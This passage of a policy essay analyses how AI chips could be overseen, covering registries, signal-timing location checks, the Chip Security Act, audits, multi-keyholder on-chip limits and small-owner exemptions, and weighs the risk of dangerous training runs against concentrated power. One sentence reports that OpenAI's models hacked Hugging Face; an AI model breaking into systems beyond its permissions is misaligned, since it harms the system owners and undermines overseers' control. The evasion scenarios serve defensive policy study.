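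The number of owners matters much more after the first sale. If one chip in ten changed hands each year without anyone telling the registry, 27% of the entries would name the wrong owner after three years. Thousands of small owners who sell old chips to pay for new ones could cause many more of these errors than a cloud company that keeps its chips until they wear out.

The biggest gap is the chips that people bought before the registry began. Scher and colleagues would trace these through the past few years' sales records at chip designers such as Nvidia and server makers such as Dell. Those records would identify many first buyers but not people who bought secondhand. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy chips from small owners or offer those owners cheap electricity in monitored buildings.

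Smuggled chips are even harder to locate. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for three to 34 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way to track chips after their first export.

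Governments may also leave gaps in chip registries. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand and may refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centers.

### Timing a chip's reply

A registry contains what owners have reported. A location check can test part of it by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time t between question and answer limits how far away the chip can be:

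d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Dividing by two accounts for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, because the answer would take at least 30 milliseconds. Several servers can narrow down the area.

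A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network can delay the signal from a nearby chip. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to enforce export rules. Enforcing those rules may only require knowing that a chip is not in China, but an authority looking for a secret cluster in Ohio needs to know which building it is in.

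Rahman thinks location checks on a large enough share of chips could rule out hidden distributed training, because the authority could track down the sites and would be warned if many chips stopped responding. But signal timing alone would at best show that many chips were somewhere in the same region. The authority would also need a registry with addresses. IAPS also recommends combining a registry with location checks.

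Knowing a chip's exact location doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This limitation is especially serious when owners rent out their chips, because the user can change without the chip moving.

Estimates of the cost differ. IAPS considers a software-only system relatively cheap, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites its estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It favors signal checks backed by physical inspections. It also recommends making a single body responsible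 for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, which matters most when chips have many owners. Without such a body, a check could show that a chip is in Malaysia without anyone knowing whether it belongs there.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. "Deployable" means working prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" means a mechanism still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The table gives the paper's ratings for five of them, along with what each can show and what it misses.

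| Mechanism | Readiness | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Deployable | Chips present that day | Unknown sites, changes between visits |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for coarse detection | Heavy electricity use | Small clusters, purpose |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Recorded holder and address | Unrecorded sales, smuggled chips, purpose |
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term | Rough location of a chip | Chips without the software, exact building, user |
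| Operation counter on the chip | Needs research | Amount of computation | Chips already in use |

The ratings describe the technology but not how many chips have it. According to Scher and colleagues, current chips lack location-tracking firmware (the built-in software that controls a device). Owners could decline an update that adds it, so Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the update with security patches that owners want anyway. A counter that owners can't tamper with would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years before enough chips have it.

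### Location checks in Congress

The main American bill on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original version as requiring security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism, up from 180 days in the original. The department could choose signal checks, but periodic inspections would also meet the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could move incriminating chips before a scheduled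 inspection. More advanced mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the bill is workable. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published by IAPS, lists checks that governments could introduce in about a year.

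In early December 2026, Congress had not yet decided whether to include the act in the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding tighter controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the act became law that month, its first requirements could take effect as late as December 2027. Decentralized runs would pass the EU's threshold soon afterwards if they followed the slower of the two trends described earlier.

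The act would help much less with dangerous runs than with smuggling, because it covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. Nobody would have to verify the location of the chips in Memphis or Abilene, or of 29,000 chips that a thousand American labs had bought domestically. An optional clause would let the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which comes close to a chip registry. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory. Somebody would also have to follow up the alerts, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely short of resources.

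### Looking for a hidden run

Rahman compares ways to catch a developer who trains a model on many small, unregistered clusters. He recommends the four measures in this table, along with ordinary investigation, and rates network monitoring as weak.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
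| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip registry works well against scattered training, which wastes computing power and so requires more chips than training at a single site. The more chips a developer has to buy, the harder it is to get them all from unrecorded sources.

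The memory limit supplements the speed limit because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster of them could hold a large model and still be too slow to require registration under the speed limit alone. Rahman recommends the 1,280-gigabyte limit that Scher and colleagues' draft now contains. He calculates that a developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. Ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would stay below the limit.

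Ordinary investigation includes following money, examining purchases and interviewing staff. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert. Investigators can also look for companies that buy far more chips than their known business needs. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a hidden run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest published model of 2024, would cost about $441 million, and private companies have trouble spending that much unnoticed.

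Registering chips works best for catching a single buyer who spreads them across many sites. If fifty institutions each bought 580 chips from their own budgets, none of the purchases would look strange. Investigators would have to find the agreement between the institutions through messages, shared staff or a tip from someone involved.

### More owners, more witnesses

The best argument that dispersal could help overseers is that a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Rahman applies this to scattered training, which needs people to buy, install and repair hardware in many places. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps the overseer because one person is enough to stop the plan. If each of k people who know about the run has an independent probability p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, that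 is 10% for ten people, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Rewards could raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would do something similar for illegal chip exports. Rahman wants a parallel program for unauthorized training runs. It would also need fixed rewards, because a share of the penalty would be a poor incentive to report a collective with no money.

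However, k is the number of people who know about the run, not the number of owners. If 10,000 investors own the chips in a building and leave every decision to the tenant, they have nothing to report. If only a dozen of the tenant's employees know what the model is for, the chance of a report is 11%. If five organizers control a network of a million households, the chance could be 5%. Contributors to an open project usually know that they are training a language model but may not know that it could be dangerous.

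The people who do know are not independent either. A small group that chooses its members for loyalty could have a p close to zero, and one threat could silence everyone at once. People abroad may have no safe way to reach the authority, which is one reason Rahman gives whistleblower programs a low rating against states. More owners would also bring more mistaken or malicious tips. If 0.1% of 980,000 registered owners were each the subject of one such tip a year, the authority would have to investigate 980 of them annually.

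Compulsory registration would make whistleblowing easier, because a witness would not need to understand the training run. Without registration, an electrician who wires up 100 AI chips in a warehouse sees nothing wrong. If every cluster of more than 16 chips had to be registered, the electrician could call a hotline and ask whether that address was listed. The hotline would not help with households that each own one chip, since a single chip would not need to be registered.

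## Oversight that does not give one party control of everyone's chips

A chip register that helps an authority find a hidden training run could also help a ruler find rivals. So any way of overseeing chips that many people own should pass two tests. It passes the safety test if it would reveal or stop a dangerous run, and the power test if the people in charge of it could not disable or seize their rivals' chips.

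Both tests are matters of degree. Revealing a run does less than stopping it, because someone still has to act on the warning. Seizing a rival's chips gives a ruler more than disabling them does, because the ruler gains a cluster as well as removing a competitor. It also matters how many people would have to cooperate in an abuse and how quickly they could carry it out.

### Many owners in a few buildings

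Chips with many owners can still be easy to inspect if they are all in a few large buildings, as at the University of Colorado. Suppose 40 independent institutions each own 20,000 H100s and spread them evenly over eight sites. Each site then holds 100,000 chips, 2,500 from each owner.

Each institution would own specific chips, identified by serial number, so the operator could not sell them or borrow against them. Each institution would also choose its own workloads and lend out chips it wasn't using. The operator would supply power and repairs, and its contract would let it cut off an owner only for listed reasons, such as a fire or a court order. The owners would vote on who operates the sites and on any run that combines several owners' chips. With one vote per institution, the richest could not take control, and requiring 30 of the 40 institutions to approve a combined run would restrain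 a reckless minority.

This does well on the safety test. Inspectors would have eight addresses to watch. The operator could keep the owners' machines on separate networks and connect them only after a vote, so nobody could quietly pool chips. A single owner could still reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months without a vote, so inspectors would need some way to detect that run.

A government can still seize the building, no matter who legally owns the chips inside. One raid would give it 100,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If each institution kept its chips on its own premises, the government would have to raid five of them to get as many. The owners could reduce this danger by splitting their chips evenly among sites in eight countries, so that no government could take more than an eighth of anyone's chips.

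Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, relies on mutual threats instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the two countries would move almost all AI chips to licensed data centers, where each could send auditors to check on the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The untraced 1.5% of chips sold by the end of 2025 would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for ten simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP.

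According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, software on the chips would eventually let either government halt work in any of these data centers. If one government seized its companies' chips to race ahead, the other could then stop it from using them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that the plan needs this threat because a race after the deal broke down would be much faster and more dangerous than a race with no prior deal.

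Plan A would also spread advanced AI over 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries. Rodriguez and Cox emphasize that it has no single global regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies and verify what the others were doing. But the halt power fails the power test, because either of two governments could disable everyone's chips. Fear of retaliation might stop them from using it against each other, but would not protect a university that both wanted to silence.

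### A register and a court

An overseer with a register but no remote switch knows where the chips are but needs other people's help to stop them. An inspector who suspected a dangerous run would ask a judge for a warrant, visit the site and then ask for an order to end the run. If the owner refused, the police would have to cut the power.

At the speed assumed throughout, n H100s need about 2.9 million / n days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If the court took two weeks, any owner with more than about 207,000 H100s could finish the run first. Colossus 2 would finish in two days. Courts are therefore better suited to overseeing many medium-sized owners than a few giants, which would have to give notice before starting a run. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous run threefold each year, that threshold would fall to about 23,000 H100s in two years.

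The slowness helps on the power test because a ruler would need inspectors, judges and police at every site, and any of them could refuse. People who want to spread compute fear losing this check, which a remote switch would remove. But where judges obey the ruler, the ruler could use the register as a list of addresses to raid. A court could keep the list sealed and give inspectors a few randomly chosen addresses at a time, which would make a quick sweep harder.

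Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends chip registration by comparing it with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The rules annoy doctors and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they have not produced a police state. Alexander guesses that similar rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison works well for a register but less well for Plan A as a whole, because Plan A could let a foreign government disable chips in the United States, a power no foreign government has over American medicines.

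### Checks that reveal only the type or size of the work

An overseer can look for large training runs without reading anyone's code or data. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes two approaches. Inference-only verification confirms that chips run only approved, finished models. Training verification lets owners train models but checks that they stay within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers training verification technically harder.

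Inference is easier to check because a machine can repeat it. The owner records each input and output, and a separate computer reruns a random sample on the approved model. If 1% of the records were false, rerunning 500 of them would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false record. The chips could still do unrecorded work, so the overseer also has to account for the rest of their capacity.

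*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that could do this in existing data centers. Only information that both sides agreed on beforehand would leave the building, and confidential data would not leave even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure workers installed the equipment correctly and nobody rewired it later.

A sensor that measures the electric current flowing to a chip reveals even less about the chip's work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), such a sensor compares the current with a reference recording of the work the owner has declared. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. But if the reference recording is corrupt, the check fails without warning. The overseer therefore has to control how the reference is made, and anyone trying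 to cheat would focus on that step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has systematically tested workload-classification software against people trying to fool it.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) says none of these tools is ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more optimistic about crude changes to existing data centers, such as limiting the data that can leave them unnoticed. These changes might take about a year to install, and developers might then need at least another year to find a way around them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data center, which would show how well the tools work together.

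These checks give whoever runs them little control over other people's chips, as long as the equipment only measures. A current sensor can't turn off a chip, although a ruler could use its readings to learn which rivals were training large models. Equipment on a site's network cables is riskier, because whoever controls it might also be able to cut the connection.

Small owners would struggle with the cost of guards and inspections. Suppose these cost $1 million a year per site. Protecting all the world's chips would then cost $52 million a year at 52 very large sites, $15.7 billion at sites of 1,000 chips, and nearly $1 trillion at sites of 16 chips, which is twice the price of the chips. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A's checks would cost less than $10 billion, but they assume that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centers. A small owner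 would have to move its chips to a shared building or do without the strongest checks.

### Audited compute accounts

Auditors could also check how a company uses its chips, much as they check how it spends money. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies report regularly on their compute and let independent auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the bookkeeping could work.

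A company would log every job, including the chip-hours it used, who started it and which model and data it involved. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals with an estimate of the error, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those classified as not improving capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers, while 7% sits idle.

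The main purpose is to slow AI development by limiting the first of those shares. In a blog post on the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by a year. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating. With additional auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6% even under significant pressure. That may be good enough for a cap on research, but it is a large error when the aim is to find a single dangerous run. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 6% of them were left out of the accounts, those 100,000 or so chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

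The same 6% error is much less dangerous when the owner is small. An owner with 290 chips could hide about 17, so roughly 1,700 such owners would have to combine their hidden chips to do the same run in 100 days.

In other ways, methods designed for a few large companies work poorly when compute is spread across many owners. Lifland points out that auditors have to check both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using any others. Dean and Larsen count the use of outside compute among the attacks that worry them most. A developer could hide work more easily if it could rent from thousands of small owners, and auditors would need a good register to look for that work.

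Audits are also expensive. OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI tokens that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used to investigate how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). A provider that rents out 290 H100s at $2 an hour each would spend 8% of its annual revenue on one such investigation, and a provider with 29 would spend 79%.

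So far, outside auditing is mostly limited to the largest companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). California has passed a law, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028, which could make more auditors available to smaller companies.

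An overseer that only wanted to find dangerous runs could ask small owners for much less. It would need to know how much compute went into each model, but not which jobs count as safety research. Each owner could submit a log of its ten largest jobs, and auditors could visit a random 5% of owners each year. If a hundred owners were secretly training a model together for 100 days, the auditors would have about a 75% chance of visiting at least one of them during the run, though they would still have to recognize that the owner's log was false.

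Audited accounts give auditors little power over chip owners, because auditors can damage an owner's reputation but can't switch off its chips. However, auditors learn a great deal about an owner's plans, and a government could use that information against its critics, especially if it chose the auditors.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes much further and proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and compute records. This requires no new technology, and it would let inspectors watch everything without giving them any control. The companies would lose most of their confidentiality, which the article argues matters little because rival states can steal trade secrets anyway. That may be true of a few famous companies, but a thousand small owners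 would need thousands of inspectors, and some of those owners would be groups with good reasons to keep their messages from governments.

### Several keys to one switch

Inspectors and auditors can warn about a training run, but a limit built into the chips could stop it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in or out of the chip. This "guarantee processor" could certify that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking training above a limit. The power to set those rules could belong to the chip's owner, to one government or to a group of states that have to agree.

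*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses similar hardware, which could also report on the data and training techniques a developer used. The political balance, however, depends mainly on who can send commands to the chips.

Suppose nine keyholders share the power to stop training runs, and an order needs at least m of their signatures to take effect. A ruler can abuse the power only if at least m keyholders give in, while 10 − m refusals are enough to block a justified shutdown. For the last two columns, suppose also that each keyholder independently has a 30% chance of giving in to a ruler and a 10% chance of refusing to sign a justified order.

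| Signatures needed | Captured keyholders needed for abuse | Refusals that block a shutdown | Chance of abuse | Chance of a blocked shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 54% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.002% | 61% |

If five of nine keyholders must agree, five captured keyholders can abuse the power and five refusals block a safety shutdown. If the threshold rises to seven, abuse takes seven captured keyholders, but only three refusals block a shutdown. With nine keyholders, any change to the threshold that makes one failure less likely makes the other more likely. Adding keyholders can reduce both risks. With 21 keyholders and a simple majority, the chance of abuse falls to 2.6%, and a blocked shutdown becomes extremely unlikely. As with chip owners, this works only if the keyholders are independent.

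More drastic orders could require more signatures. Five keyholders might pause one run for two weeks, while extending the pause would take seven and switching off all of an owner's chips would take nine. If a ruler had captured five keyholders and used them to pause a run wrongfully, the pause would end after two weeks unless the ruler captured two more.

Software updates could create another way to shut chips down. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install new firmware about every three months or block the chip. If each update needed seven signatures, three keyholders could disable every chip within a few months by refusing to sign. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider extending the deadline when keyholders disagree and giving the chips a basic set of rules to fall back on.

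Petrie and colleagues also consider making some workloads impossible for anyone to forbid. If these included running existing models, newspapers and opposition parties could keep using AI even if a ruler captured all nine keyholders. But the keyholders also couldn't stop people from running a dangerous model once someone had trained it.

The keyholders' signatures offer little protection if a designer has hidden a way around them in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the chip, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly allow a forbidden run, though either might be able to lock the chips by changing its own processor's output. They also recommend thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices, these tests would have a 63%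 chance of including at least one.

On-chip limits would not replace a register. The original idea did not require any authority to know who owned the chips or where they were, but Petrie and colleagues now think that is infeasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the realistic aim is hardware that shows signs of tampering, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Somebody then has to check the chips in person, which is harder when the chips are spread across thousands of sites. The hardware is also years from widespread use and would not affect chips people already own.

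### Leaving small owners alone

Owners below a certain size could be exempt from oversight. If their chips aren't registered or monitored, nobody can use the oversight system to disable or seize them. This exemption would cover most of the alternatives to concentrated AI that the Decentralization Research Center describes, which fall outside the safety debate about a few leading systems.

The exemption is safe only while exempt owners are too small to train a dangerous model, even together. Suppose the exemption limit is 290 H100s and a dangerous run takes 10^26 FLOP. Then 100 exempt owners would have to cooperate to finish the run in 100 days. The table shows what happens if the compute required falls threefold each year.

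| Years from now | Exempt owners needed if the limit stays at 290 H100s | Limit that would still require 100 owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 290 H100s |
| 1 | 34 | 97 |
| 2 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Soon after the fourth year, one exempt owner could do the run alone. At the fastest rate of progress that Barnett cites, this would happen in just over a year. So the limit has to fall, and each reduction would extend monitoring to people who had bought their chips on the understanding that they were exempt. Letting them keep the exemption for old chips would be fairer, but better methods make those chips more dangerous.

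A limit on each owner's chips also needs to cover chips the owner rents. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably detect customers who split up their work to avoid a limit. Such detection would not help if the exempt owners used their own chips.

The case for exempting phones and ordinary computers is stronger. Aarne and Petrie think consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt because small amounts of unmonitored compute would not prevent oversight of the most powerful models. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's designers estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If the world were on track to have about twice as much consumer hardware, the designers would consider limiting its production or redesigning the chips so they could not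 train AI.

The estimate also depends on training methods. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the share would be about 1% or less after two years. Barnett warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An exemption for households would then fail the safety test, and ending it would require monitoring everyone's computer.

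### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Would it reveal or stop a dangerous run? | Could whoever runs it disable or seize rivals' chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Many owners in a few inspected buildings | Mostly, if inspectors can tell what the chips are doing | Yes, though sites in several countries limit the damage |
| Register and courts | It reveals where chips are; courts may be too slow for the largest sites | Not remotely; raids need judges and police |
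| Checks on the type or size of work | It could reveal large training runs, but the tools are not ready | Hardly, if the equipment only measures |
| Audited compute accounts | Often, but a 6% error could hide a run at a giant company | No, though auditors could pass on secrets |
| On-chip limits with several keyholders | It could stop runs on new chips once the hardware exists | Yes, if enough keyholders agree or refuse to sign updates |
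| Exemption for small holdings | No; it relies on exempt owners being too small | No |

A government could combine these measures by exempting the smallest owners, registering everyone else and using courts to stop most suspicious runs. Only sites that could finish a dangerous run before a court could act would need an on-chip limit with several keyholders. The keyholders could then stop a giant company but could not shut down the chips of the medium-sized institutions that are meant to provide political balance. As training methods improved, however, more of those institutions would be able to finish a dangerous run that quickly, so they would need the limit too.

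### The case that nothing passes both tests

People who want to consolidate chips under monitoring can argue that the two tests contradict each other. Any power to stop a dangerous run can also be used to stop a harmless one, but an overseer without that power can only watch and hope that someone else acts in time. Courts and exemptions, the arrangements that best protect owners from abuse, are also the first to fail as training gets cheaper. And if someone does train a dangerous model, governments would have to control even the few chips needed to run it. A society that rejects moderate control now could therefore end up with a catastrophe or far more intrusive control.

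The first part of this argument doesn't account for how much such powers can differ. The power to pause one very large run for two weeks, which requires five of nine signatures, is much less useful to a tyrant than a switch for every chip in the country. Consolidation can also fail on safety grounds if military data centers are exempt, as Buterin expects them to be.

The argument about cheaper training is harder to answer, because dividing the keys among more people does not slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, which none of the arrangements above does. Without such restrictions, any size limit or compute threshold gains only a few years. But restricting research would give the overseer power over what people may study as well as over their chips.

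Opponents of monitoring object that a future government could keep the monitoring and drop the safeguards. One vote can repeal a law that protects owners, but the buildings, sensors and switches would remain. Alexander defends Plan A but concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the plan's ban on new openly published models without requiring companies to share their research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly concedes that rules that depend on judgments of risk are less robust if the government is malicious or incompetent.

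But a ruler could already find most of the chips without a new system. Alexander also points out that in January the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, and hardly anyone objected. So a register would add less to a government's power than critics of the register fear.

This reply is much weaker for remote switches, which would give governments a new power over chips in other people's buildings. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer safeguards that are physically hard to remove. After a change of government, chips without a remote switch would still lack one, and sites abroad would still be outside the reach of the new government's police.
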